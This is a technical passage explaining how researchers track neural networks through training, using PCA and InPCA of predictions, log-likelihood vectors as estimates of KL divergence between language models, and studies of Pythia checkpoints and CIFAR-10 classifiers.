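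A turn in a PCA plot can be an artefact, and Carroll and colleagues say they consider this one meaningful only because it matches the loss on new tasks. The two components explained 27.5% of the variance, so points close together in the plot may be far apart in function space. The distances measured directly between the models' predictions and the two solutions are therefore stronger evidence than the plot.

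Logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave nearly the same paths as the full set, but evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different paths. All the turns began in the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising. The learning-rate schedule alone cannot explain the turns, because models with different numbers of tasks turned at different times under the same schedule. Three smaller architectures showed similar behaviour.

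With known reference solutions, researchers can track a model without PCA. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combined the distances to both solutions into one number,

½ + [d(model, general) − d(model, memorising)] / [2 d(general, memorising)],

which is 0 for a model that matches the general solution and 1 for one that matches the memorising solution. In linear regression, these are ridge and dMMSE. They also applied it to a task with several possible next symbols, where they used a symmetric version of KL divergence between whole distributions. A value of one half can mean that a model is midway between the solutions or that it is equally far from both, so they reported the separate distances too.

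### Loss against complexity

A model that ends near dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge, which raises the question of why it approaches ridge at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training favours simple solutions early on and accurate ones later. They borrow the argument from Bayesian statistics, where, with n data points, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

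n × loss + LLC × log n.

The loss here is an average negative log-likelihood. Since n grows faster than log n, accuracy eventually outweighs complexity. Suppose ridge has a loss 0.01 higher than dMMSE and an LLC 50 lower. The preference then switches from ridge to dMMSE at about 54,500 data points, or at about 117,000 if the difference in loss is 0.005.

With few tasks, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the model should approach dMMSE without a detour towards ridge. With more tasks, memorising them requires a more complex solution and has a smaller advantage in loss, so the model should approach ridge first and stay near it longer. Carroll and colleagues found that the difference in loss did shrink. The LLC of the models that ended near dMMSE rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge at around the point where the detours began.

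Other results fit the theory less well. The estimated LLC stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, perhaps because the models only partly reproduced dMMSE. The theory also implies that every model should eventually leave ridge, but those with the longest task lists never did. The researchers consider whether these models had too little capacity, trained too briefly or became less able to change late in training, but they don't settle on an explanation. There is also no proof that gradient descent follows the Bayesian rule.

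Wurgaft and colleagues tested a related account more directly. They modelled a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions, with weights that depend on each solution's loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters, the model closely matched the transformers' predictions throughout training, including under conditions not used for fitting. They needed the predictions themselves for this test because a squared error doesn't show whether a prediction is above or below the target.

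### Whether losses would have shown the turn

Carroll and colleagues did not run PCA on the losses at individual positions. A noise-free example with two positions, whose targets are 2 and 0, suggests what they would have found.

| Solution | Predictions | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 2 |
| Ridge | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| dMMSE | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A model that moves down the table turns by 90 degrees in the space of predictions and by 63 degrees in the space of losses, while its average loss falls steadily. A vector of losses on the same inputs would therefore probably have revealed the detour, even though the average would not. In the real experiment, the average loss on the root task followed the first component, and the turn appeared on the second.

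Identifying ridge from the losses would have been less certain. Predictions of 3 and −1 also give losses of 1 and 1, so a checkpoint can have the same losses as ridge while making different predictions. This is unlikely across thousands of positions, but recording signed errors would rule it out without extra compute or storage.

Average losses can show the turn if the probe sequences come from the right distribution. Let g be the solution with the lowest possible expected error on some distribution of sequences. For any model f,

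expected loss of f = expected loss of g + expected squared difference between f and g.

This is the squared-error version of splitting the log loss into entropy and KL divergence. Ridge is the best solution for new tasks, so a rising loss on new tasks means the model's predictions there are moving away from ridge. Similarly, the loss on sequences from all M training tasks measures the distance from dMMSE. With enough sequences, these two average losses would track both distances without any stored predictions. The root task alone is not suitable for this, because the best solution there is to use its coefficients every time.

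Choosing these two sets of sequences requires some idea of what the model might be learning. PCA on the predictions revealed the difference between ridge and dMMSE from the root task alone, before the researchers added either solution to the plot.

### Where the two solutions differ

Ridge needs about eight examples to estimate the eight unknown coefficients well, while dMMSE needs only enough to identify one task on its list, usually two or three for a list of 100 tasks. The two solutions therefore differ most after the first few examples, and Carroll and colleagues found that the third, fourth and fifth predictions contributed most to the second component.

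The first prediction is less useful when the list of tasks is long. With no examples, ridge predicts zero and dMMSE uses the average of the listed tasks. Their average squared difference is 8/M, which corresponds to 2 nats for 16 tasks but only 0.25 for 128. By the last predictions in a root-task sequence, both solutions' coefficients are nearly right and their predictions largely agree. A probe set of only each sequence's final prediction would have been almost useless for detecting the turn, whether the researchers recorded predictions or losses.

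On new tasks, dMMSE and ridge differ even late in a sequence, because dMMSE can only use averages of the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues made this test more demanding by choosing tasks midway between two training tasks. On these, a transformer trained on 32 tasks performed like dMMSE, and one trained on 32,768 performed as well as ridge.

The probe set can be small if it includes the right positions. Carroll and colleagues obtained similar paths with 16 sequences, which give 256 predictions per checkpoint.

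## Loss vectors that approximate distances between distributions

In the regression experiments, the distance between two checkpoints' predictions determined the KL divergence between them exactly. For language models, losses can only approximate this divergence, and only if the two models give similar probabilities to ordinary text. The spread of the differences between their losses over many texts then estimates the KL divergence between their full distributions. This is the strongest argument for recording losses alone, because researchers can estimate the distance between distributions without storing them.

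*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* derives this result. Each model's log-likelihood vector has one entry per text,

ℓᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x),

which is the sum of the log-probabilities that model i gives to the tokens of text x, or the text's total loss with the sign reversed. The texts average 972 bytes, so each entry adds up a few hundred token losses. Working with whole texts also makes it possible to compare models with different tokenizers. Such models have no common list of next tokens, but each of them gives the whole text a probability.

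### From a variance to a divergence

Let p₀ be the distribution that the probe texts come from. The main result is

2 KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) ≈ Var[ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x)], for texts x drawn from p₀.

The approximation assumes both models are close to p₀. The derivation below is shorter than the original proof and starts from an expansion that Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. It assumes that dᵢ = log pᵢ(x) − log p₀(x) is small, and E denotes the average over texts from p₀.

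1. A model's probabilities sum to one, so E[exp(dᵢ)] = 1. Since exp(d) is about 1 + d + d²/2, it follows that E[dᵢ] ≈ −E[dᵢ²]/2. The average of dᵢ is therefore much smaller than its typical size.
2. The KL divergence is the average of dᵢ − dⱼ over texts from model i. To average over texts from p₀ instead, weight each text by pᵢ/p₀, which is exp(dᵢ), or about 1 + dᵢ. This gives KL ≈ E[dᵢ] − E[dⱼ] + E[dᵢ²] − E[dᵢdⱼ].
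3. Substituting the result of step 1 for the first two terms gives KL ≈ E[(dᵢ − dⱼ)²]/2.
4. The unknown log p₀ cancels in dᵢ − dⱼ, leaving ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ. By step 1, the mean of this difference is so small that subtracting it before squaring makes almost no difference, and the average square becomes a variance.
5. Replace the average over p₀ with an average over N texts drawn independently from it.

If the differences dᵢ have typical size λ, the result is of order λ², the first four steps introduce an error of order λ³, and sampling adds another error of order λ²/√N.

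An example with three possible texts shows how close the approximation can be. Suppose one model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, another gives them 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, and the texts come from the first model. The log-ratios are 0.1054, −0.0953 and −0.0953. Their average is the KL divergence, 0.00503, and their variance is 0.01007, compared with 0.01005 for 2KL.

Unlike the variance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, but the order hardly matters when the models are close. In the example, twice the KL divergence in the opposite direction is 0.01002. A version without the subtraction in step 4 was already in use for other purposes. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) recommends half the average squared log-ratio as a good, though biased, estimate of KL divergence. The average squared log-ratio in the example is 0.01009.

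### What double-centring removes

To compare many models at once, the mapping method puts the log-likelihoods in a matrix with one row per model and one column per text. It subtracts each row's average from that row, and then each column's average from that column. This is double-centring. If qᵢ is the resulting row for model i,

2 KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N.

Centring the columns, as ordinary PCA also does, leaves the distances between models unchanged. Centring the rows is the important difference. It removes each model's average loss, which trajectory PCA normally keeps. The two kinds of distance are related by

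‖ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ‖² = ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² + N(ℓ̄ᵢ − ℓ̄ⱼ)²,

where ℓ̄ᵢ is model i's average log-likelihood. In the small PCA example with losses of (5, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 1), the squared distance between the first and last checkpoints is 20. Their average losses are 4 and 1, so the last term is 2 × 3² = 18, and double-centring leaves a squared distance of only 2.

For nearby checkpoints, the last term is negligible, and Oyama and colleagues show that the centred and uncentred estimates are equally accurate to leading order. Over a whole training run, this term can dominate, so a PCA plot of raw losses may mostly show the average loss falling.

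Double-centring also keeps the distances unchanged when a numerical problem lowers all of one model's log-likelihoods by the same amount, or lowers every model's log-likelihood for one text by the same amount. It doesn't remove errors specific to one model on one text.

Double centring removes each model's average log-likelihood, so the vectors no longer show directly whether a model improved. However, the remaining pattern is closely related to that average. Across almost 1,000 models, a linear regression on the double-centred vectors predicted average log-likelihood with a correlation of 0.994.

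### Right on average, wrong at each position

An appendix to *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* gives a token-level version that needs only one text. For each model, it takes the log-probability of every token and subtracts the mean. The squared distance between two models' resulting vectors approximates twice the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, summed over the text.

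This version requires a shared tokenizer and two more assumptions. One is that predictions depend only on a limited number of recent tokens, so that averages over a long text converge. The other is that the expected log-ratio between the models is the same at every position. In practice it varies, since one model may be much better at predicting names but no better at predicting punctuation. These differences add to the variance, so the estimate tends to be too high.

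The 2026 work by Oyama and colleagues applies more directly to per-token loss vectors. It uses fixed pairs of a prompt and a response, and records each model's log-probability for the response given the prompt. Half the average squared difference between two models' log-probabilities approximates the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over prompts. If the prompt is the beginning of a text and the response is the next token, these log-probabilities are the per-token losses with the sign reversed.

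The result therefore applies to the loss vectors from the induction-head study, which contain one token from each of 10,000 sequences. For two nearby checkpoints, the squared distance between these vectors, divided by 20,000, approximates the average KL divergence between their next-token predictions. Taking each token from a different sequence was also a good choice. Oyama and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of responses, the uncentred estimate varies least when each response comes from a different prompt.

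Loss vectors can approximate distances between distributions even though each loss depends only on the probability assigned to the token that came next. For example, suppose a context recurs throughout the probe set, and tokens A, B and C follow it with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. An earlier checkpoint predicts exactly these probabilities, and a later one predicts 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23.

| Token that follows | How often | Squared change in loss |
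|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 25% | 0.0059 |
| C | 25% | 0.0070 |

The average squared change is 0.0032, which is twice the KL divergence. Each individual squared change is either zero or about double that average, so only the average over many positions estimates the divergence.

For the same reason, the estimate can't show which wrong token gained probability at a given position, though stored distributions would. When the next token is A, the squared change is zero whether probability moved from C to B or from B to C.

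### Comparisons with other estimates

Testing the approximation is hard because the exact KL divergence between two language models over whole texts is intractable, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* explains. The simplest alternative is to generate texts with one model and average the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities for them. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative.

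The KL divergence between next-token distributions is easy to calculate exactly. The mapping researchers did this for Llama-2-7b and its chat version, using the full softmax outputs at every position in 10,000 texts. They summed the results over each text and compared the sums with the token-level estimates from the losses, finding a correlation of 0.893. This direct comparison supports using losses to rank texts by how much two models differ on them. It is weaker evidence about scale, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

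For 287 models that share a tokenizer, the researchers also compared text-level distances with a reference, the token-level estimates, and found a correlation of 0.904. Both measures are based on losses, so this test shows only that they agree with each other.

Oyama and colleagues made a more independent comparison by having models generate their own responses. The rank correlation between the loss-based and generation-based estimates was 0.94 with eight models and 10,000 prompts, and 0.83 with 24 models and 1,000 prompts. All these tests compared finished models rather than checkpoints from one run. Checkpoints saved close together late in training should be easier to compare this way than finished models, while early checkpoints should be harder.

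### Where the approximation should fail

In the earlier example of "The cat", most of the probability moves from "the" to verbs, so the two distributions are far apart. The KL divergence is 1.23 nats in one direction and 0.87 in the other, and half the variance of the log-ratio depends on where the next words come from.

| Next words drawn from | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.27 |
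| Later checkpoint | 0.44 |
| True frequencies | 0.46 |

Real probe texts correspond to the last row, where the estimate is little more than half the smaller of the two true values.

The assumption of small differences fails for whole texts even when the checkpoints are close. A divergence of 0.05 bits per byte, which is typical of neighbouring checkpoints in the study described below, amounts to about 34 nats for a 972-byte text. The standard deviation of the log-ratio is then about 8 nats, which corresponds to a factor of several thousand in the text's probability. The expansion in step 1 doesn't work for differences that large.

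The approximation can still hold because the change at each token is much smaller. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. The variance of the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens if the changes at different tokens are uncorrelated.

Early in training, the changes in loss on different tokens are correlated, because the loss falls on almost every token. The probe texts have similar numbers of bytes but different numbers of tokens, since tokenizers split code or strings of digits into more tokens than ordinary prose of the same length. Suppose the texts average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the loss falls by 1 nat on every token. The total loss then falls by 300 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Half the variance, which is the estimate of the KL divergence, is 5,000 nats per text,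 or 7.4 bits per byte. If the later model were close to the true distribution, the KL divergence would be nearer 300 nats, or 0.4 bits per byte. Double-centring doesn't prevent this error, because it removes only a change that is equal for every text, and an equal change on every token adds up to a larger change for texts with more tokens.

The choice of probe texts can produce the opposite error. Suppose model A writes ordinary text, and model B does the same half of the time but otherwise produces gibberish. B gives each ordinary text half the probability that A gives it. If the probe texts are all ordinary, the log-ratio is 0.69 on every one, so its variance is zero and the estimated distance is zero, although the true KL divergence of A from B is 0.69 nats. Including some texts generated by the models would reveal the difference.

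The proof works for probe texts from any source close to all the models, including one of the models. Texts that appeared in a model's training data are therefore less of a problem for double-centred distances than for average losses.

Quadrupling the number of texts halves the sampling error, and choosing them carefully can also reduce it. In *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models*, Oyama, Kishino and colleagues (2025) selected texts with probabilities proportional to how much their log-likelihoods varied across models. They gave less weight to texts with a higher chance of selection, to avoid biasing the estimate. About 2,200 texts chosen this way gave an estimate as accurate as 5,000 chosen at random. In a training study, texts selected for their variation among early checkpoints might not capture what the model learns later.

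### Pythia's path through training

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the method to checkpoints of the Pythia models. They used 10,000 texts and models of five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with seven additional random seeds for the smallest. Most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, with closer spacing at the very start.

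| Comparison | Estimated KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints, early in training | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints, later in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different seeds, final checkpoint | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes, final checkpoint | 0.15 to 1.7 |

The early range excludes the first 1,430 steps, when the learning rate was still rising and most of the estimates were above 10 bits per byte. The later decline shows that the models' predictions on these texts changed less and less, although a falling learning rate would produce some of that decline by itself. Sampling error is too small to explain the decline. For the smallest model, the estimate between steps 10,000 and 11,000 was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.0011.

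The largest values seem too high for two working models trained on the same data. Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. If the largest model's own writing has a similar entropy, a divergence of 1.7 bits per byte would mean that encoding this writing takes more than three times as many bits with the smallest model's predictions as with the largest model's. Differences in token counts may account for part of the excess. With the standard deviation of 100 tokens assumed above, a gap of 0.4 nats per token between the models would add about 1.2 bits per byte to the estimate. Comparisons between late checkpoints are much more reliable because their average losses are almost equal.

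Kishino and colleagues also measured how the distance from a chosen checkpoint grew with further training. They fitted

squared distance ∝ (number of steps)^c.

In a random walk, c is 1, so ten times as many steps produce ten times the squared distance. If c is 0.2, the squared distance grows by a factor of only 1.6. The table gives the exponents for steps 120,000 to 130,000.

| Parameters | c for weights | c for log-likelihoods |
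|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The weights thus kept drifting roughly like a random walk, while the log-likelihoods stayed in a much smaller region. The researchers attribute this to many different weights giving the same outputs. Swapped neurons are an unlikely cause within a single run, because training moves the weights in small steps and a swap would usually require a large jump. It is more plausible that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

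A low exponent could also come from short-lived fluctuations. If each checkpoint's outputs jitter around a slowly moving average, the squared distance would be large after the first 1,000 steps and grow little after that. If it followed 1 + 0.05t, with t in thousands of steps, fitting a power law over ten checkpoints would give an exponent of about 0.16. Saving checkpoints more often than every 1,000 steps would help distinguish fluctuation from slow diffusion. With either explanation, the predictions on the probe texts changed far less than the weights' continuing drift would suggest.

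The researchers tested whether the logarithm caused the low exponents by replacing each coordinate q with exp(q). The exponents changed by no more than 0.01. This test may be weaker than it appears, because the researchers divide the coordinates by about 3,700 to express distances in bits per byte. A deviation of 100 nats becomes 0.027, and for numbers that small, exp(q) is almost exactly 1 + q. If the researchers applied exp after this scaling, the exponents would have stayed nearly the same whether or not the logarithm mattered.

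Kishino and colleagues also prepared the data in ways that could hide real changes. Like the mapping researchers, they clipped the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods, which probably affected the first checkpoints most. They then removed the 300 texts with the largest jumps between neighbouring checkpoints. The worst was a meaningless, repetitive string of symbols, but a text that a model suddenly learned to predict could also meet the criterion. They also excluded one damaged checkpoint and two seeds whose runs had spikes in the loss. Those seeds had been unusually far from the others, so the method is also useful for finding runs that went wrong.

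When PCA was run on all five model sizes together, the leading components followed nearly the same course for every size. The sizes differed in later components, so in a plot of the first two, the models would have appeared to behave alike even though the full distances between them were large. In a three-dimensional t-SNE plot, one model's path formed a spiral, but the spiral's period changed with the plot's settings, and the researchers treat the spiral mainly as an artefact.

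The researchers also note that they did not test texts from other sources, though another random sample of 10,000 texts from the same collection gave almost the same distances between checkpoints of the smallest model, with a correlation of 0.99. Their training analysis covers only Pythia, and they call their account of the low exponents preliminary.

### From measuring models to steering them

In their 2026 study, Oyama and colleagues used log-likelihood vectors to measure how prompts change a model's predictions. For 552 models, they kept the responses fixed and repeated the prompt, added "Let's think step by step," or did both. Doing both shifted a model's vector by nearly the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median error of about 6%. Researchers could use the same approach to find when during training a model starts to respond to such changes.

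*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models with a Target Model* (2026) uses log-likelihoods to choose training data. The aim is to make one model's predictions more like another's by changing how much text comes from each of 17 domains, such as computer code or scientific papers. The method calculates both models' average log-likelihood per token in each domain and multiplies the domain's usual share by

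exp(target's average − current model's average),

then rescales the shares to add up to one. If the target is ahead by 0.5 nats per token on code and by 0.1 everywhere else, the ratio of code to other text rises by a factor of 1.49.

The researchers recalculated the shares at intervals during one training run, combined them into a single fixed mixture and trained the model again. The model had 124 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps. The retrained model ended closer to the target than a model trained on the usual mixture, according to the loss-based estimate of KL divergence. In a separate comparison, the model's path in log-likelihood space depended much more on the mixture than on which texts the researchers sampled from it.

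Seventeen average losses were enough to move the model closer to the target, but distillation, which trains the model to imitate the target's predictions directly, brought the two even closer when it was possible.

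## Full class probabilities of image classifiers during training

Image classifiers have so few classes that researchers can keep every probability and measure distances between output distributions without estimating them from losses. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues did this for more than 150,000 checkpoints and found that very different networks make similar predictions as they learn the right answers.

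### 2,296 networks in one space

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as "cat" and "ship". At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the probability of every class for all 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images. The training images alone give 500,000 numbers per checkpoint, of which 450,000 can vary independently.

The 2,296 networks differed in several ways:

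- Architecture: a fully connected network, two convolutional networks, a small and a large residual network, and a vision transformer.
- Optimiser, the rule for updating the weights: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with Nesterov momentum, or Adam.
- Batch size and learning rate.
- Regularisation: with or without weight decay, which keeps weights small, and with or without randomly cropped and flipped images.
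- Initial weights: ten random seeds.

About 70 checkpoints per network gave 151,407 sets of predictions. The researchers started with 3,120 CIFAR-10 networks and excluded those that failed to train, so the results provide little evidence about failed runs. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, used three architectures and 792 checkpoints.

### The distance between two classifiers

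Let p and p′ be two checkpoints' probabilities for one image. Their overlap is Σ_c √(p_c p′_c), which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. The Bhattacharyya distance is minus the logarithm of the overlap, averaged over the N images:

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) p′ₙ(c)).

Suppose one checkpoint gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", while another gives it 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "ship". The overlap between the two distributions is 0.4 and the distance is 0.92.

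The logarithm is needed because the researchers treat a checkpoint as one distribution over all possible labellings of the dataset, so the overlaps for separate images are multiplied together. Even if two checkpoints overlap by 0.99 on every image, the product over 50,000 images is about 10⁻²¹⁸. A Hellinger distance calculated from this product would be at its maximum for almost every pair of checkpoints. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the average distance per image in this example is about 0.01.

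This doesn't count against taking square roots at each position before running PCA, which adds separate Hellinger distances instead of multiplying overlaps. Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances can also give similar plots. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) maps how a language model's estimate of a distribution changes as it reads more data. Its two-dimensional plots preserved 91% of the Hellinger distances and 90% of the Bhattacharyya distances.

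### Why squared distances can be negative

Mao and colleagues mapped the checkpoints with intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Visualizing probabilistic models*. InPCA works like PCA but replaces squared straight-line distances with Bhattacharyya distances.

1. Put the distance between every pair of checkpoints in a matrix D.
2. Double-centre it by calculating W = −LDL/2, where L is the matrix that subtracts averages.
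3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of W, and sort them by the eigenvalues' absolute size.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute size to get the checkpoints' coordinates.

Unlike ordinary PCA, InPCA can have negative eigenvalues, because sometimes no set of points in ordinary space has the required distances. An example adapted from Quinn and colleagues uses three coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The fair coin is 0.256 from each of the others, and those two are 1.614 apart. InPCA treats these numbers as squared lengths, so the lengths are 0.506, 0.506 and 1.271. No triangle has these sides, since the two short ones add up to only 1.012.

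InPCA solves this by adding a second axis, along which squared differences are subtracted from the squared distance. The biased coins sit at −0.635 and +0.635 on the first, ordinary axis, with the fair coin halfway between them. On that axis alone, the fair coin's squared distance from each biased coin is 0.404, which is 0.148 more than the required 0.256. Moving the fair coin 0.384 along the second axis subtracts the extra 0.148.

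InPCA reproduces every distance exactly when all the components are used, but a two-dimensional plot can mislead. Readers judge distance as if the squared differences along both axes were added, whereas InPCA subtracts them for some components. The second component on CIFAR-10 was one of these, so some checkpoints appeared more than 4 units from the correct labels in the plot, although their actual distance was less than 0.2.

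### Progress from ignorance to truth

Two fixed points helped the researchers compare runs. "Ignorance" gives every class the same probability, and "truth" gives the correct class a probability of one. The square roots of an image's class probabilities are a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to one. The shortest path between two distributions under the Fisher metric, called a geodesic, is an arc of a great circle on this sphere. With ten classes, a point that is a fraction α of the way from ignorance to truth gives the correct class a probability of

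cos²((1 − α)θ), where θ = arccos(1/√10) ≈ 71.6°,

and divides the rest equally. Halfway along, the correct class has 0.66 on every image and each wrong class has 0.04.

A checkpoint's progress is the α of the nearest point on this path, where distance is the angle on the sphere, averaged over images. The researchers compared runs at equal progress instead of equal training steps so that two networks that followed the same path at different speeds would not look different.

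Progress was closely related to training error (R² = 0.95), but the two are not the same. With ten classes, a model that is certain of every answer but wrong on two thirds of the images still has a progress of 1.

### What separated the paths

The researchers used "explained stress" to describe how well a few components preserve the matrix W. It is

1 − √(sum of squared eigenvalues left out / sum of all squared eigenvalues).

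| Predictions | First three components | First 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

Explained stress gives extra weight to the largest components, so it should not be read as explained variance. Even one long random walk would score 92% on its first three components, the artefact known from trajectory PCA, but thousands of independent walks would score close to zero because each would move in its own directions. The high score for thousands of networks together is therefore much better evidence of shared structure than a similar score for one run.

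Paths differed mainly by architecture. Convolutional and residual networks formed one group, and fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Within each group, checkpoints with equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average. Optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect, while weight decay usually made little difference. Cropping and flipping the images also made little difference for most networks, although it split the test paths of fully connected networks and transformers in two. The large residual network followed nearly the same path as the small one but made more progress with the same number of updates.

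Networks that differed only in their initial weights stayed close together, typically about 0.05 from their average. Erhan and colleagues had seen such runs diverge and never come close again, perhaps partly because they used test images and t-SNE, which does not preserve large distances. On the training images, all networks that fit the labels must end near the same point. Mao and colleagues also found that runs with different initial weights moved slightly apart on the test images as training progressed.

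Even with the full distributions, the results depended on the method of analysis. Ordinary PCA on the same probabilities explained 91% of the variance with three components. Compared with InPCA, however, it separated the architectures much more, placed the geodesic closer to the networks' paths and hid a group of unusual checkpoints that were visible with InPCA.

### The same study with losses only

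For one image with correct class y, the truth gives every other class a probability of zero. Therefore

distance from p to the truth = −log √p_y = half the loss,

distance from p to p′ = −log [√(p_y p′_y) + Σ_{c≠y} √(p_c p′_c)].

The first line can be computed from the loss alone, provided that the label gives the correct class probability 1. The second also depends on the probability of every wrong class, unless one of the checkpoints gives the correct class probability 1. The ImageNet residual networks were trained on labels that gave the correct class 0.9 and split the rest among the other classes, so the distance to the label depends on the probability of every class.

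Losses do limit the distance between two imperfect checkpoints. The sum over wrong classes lies between 0 and √((1 − p_y)(1 − p′_y)), so

−log [√(p_y p′_y) + √((1 − p_y)(1 − p′_y))] ≤ distance ≤ average of the two losses.

KL divergence has no such upper limit. In the cat example, both losses are 0.92, so the distance could be anything from 0 to 0.92, and it is in fact 0.92. If both checkpoints give "cat" 0.99, they can be at most 0.01 apart. The probabilities of the wrong classes therefore matter most early in training and on test images that the network gets wrong.

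Several of the findings could have been made from losses alone. The first InPCA component mostly followed the distance to the truth, which is half the average loss. The losses would also have shown that the larger residual network learned faster, and Mao and colleagues say that they could have used training error instead of progress without changing the conclusions much.

Per-image losses could also have shown why the networks left the geodesic. Halfway along the geodesic, every image has a loss of 0.42. A network that has learned the easy half of the images, but still assigns equal probability to every class on the rest, has a loss of 0 on each easy image and 2.30 on each of the others. The researchers suggest that learning easy images first bends the paths, and per-image losses record this order directly.

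About 1,500 of the unusual checkpoints, from 370 runs, had an error of 90%, the same as guessing. InPCA separated them from ignorance because their probabilities were far from equal, but their losses would have done so too. The outlying region covers checkpoints at a distance of more than 2 from the truth, which means an average loss above 4, while ignorance has a loss of 2.30. Over half of these runs later reached zero training error.

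It is less clear whether losses would have separated the architectures. Researchers could test this by merging each image's wrong classes into one outcome and repeating the analysis with the lower bound above as the distance. Mao and colleagues released their data and code, so the networks would not need to be retrained. They also report that fully connected networks make the same kinds of mistakes on test images. Losses could show whether these networks fail on the same images, but class probabilities are needed to show whether they mistake a cat for the same wrong class.

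### Why so few dimensions

Mao and colleagues suggested that training deep networks might be a much simpler problem than the number of weights implies. Their further experiments point to a more limited explanation, that much of the result comes from the networks sharing a starting point and a target.

Another map used only four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. With the outlying checkpoints excluded, it preserved distances about as well as the first eight components of the original map. Networks trained on random labels also followed low-dimensional paths, so the labels do not need to contain a pattern for such paths to appear. When these networks then trained on the correct labels, most joined the usual path within about three passes through the data.

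A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), found that linear models trained on CIFAR-10 cover a region similar to that of deep networks. A map built from the linear models alone preserved the distances between all the models almost as well as the original map. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on something special about deep networks.

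The follow-up also gives a mathematical explanation for linear regression. If r₀ is the list of initial errors, gradient descent with learning rate a leaves errors of

r_t = (I − aK)ᵗ r₀

after t steps, where K contains the inner products between inputs, divided by their number. Along the i-th eigenvector of K, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − aλᵢ per step. In typical data, the eigenvalues λᵢ fall roughly exponentially, so suppose that λᵢ = exp(−c(i − 1)). After T steps, the model has moved substantially only along directions where aλᵢT is at least about 1, and there are roughly 1 + log(aT)/c of these. With a = 0.5, c = 1 and 1,000 steps, that is about seven directions. Ten times as many steps would add only two or three.

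The data cannot fully explain why the paths are low-dimensional, because the 2023 study found such paths even for artificial inputs that varied equally in all directions. The 2025 analysis also includes the number of steps and the size of the initial weights relative to the weights being learned as factors. Widely scattered starting points spread the paths over more dimensions.

*A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022), by members of the same group, found shared low-dimensional structure across different image tasks. Language models may behave differently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures the KL divergence between models that differ only in their seed. The models diverge sharply when they start to use context, and on infrequent content words they may end up further apart than they began.

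### Comparing distributions in pieces

Language models' vocabularies have thousands of times as many tokens as CIFAR-10 has classes. For 10,000 positions, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 200 checkpoints, the full distributions take about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 8 megabytes for four-byte losses. Two bytes are enough for log-probabilities, but very small probabilities would round to zero if stored directly.

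A disk can hold 200 gigabytes easily, and the analysis never needs all of it in memory. Like PCA, InPCA needs only a 200 × 200 matrix, and each entry is a sum over positions. A program can therefore work through one position at a time:

1. Load the 200 distributions for that position, which take 20 megabytes.
2. Take the square roots and multiply the resulting 200 × 50,000 matrix by its own transpose. This gives the overlap of every pair of checkpoints.
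3. Take minus the logarithm of each overlap and add the results to a running total.
4. After the last position, divide the totals by 10,000.

For ordinary PCA, the program adds up inner products of the probabilities instead and centres the matrix at the end. Either way, the calculation takes about ten trillion multiplications, which is little work for a modern graphics processor.

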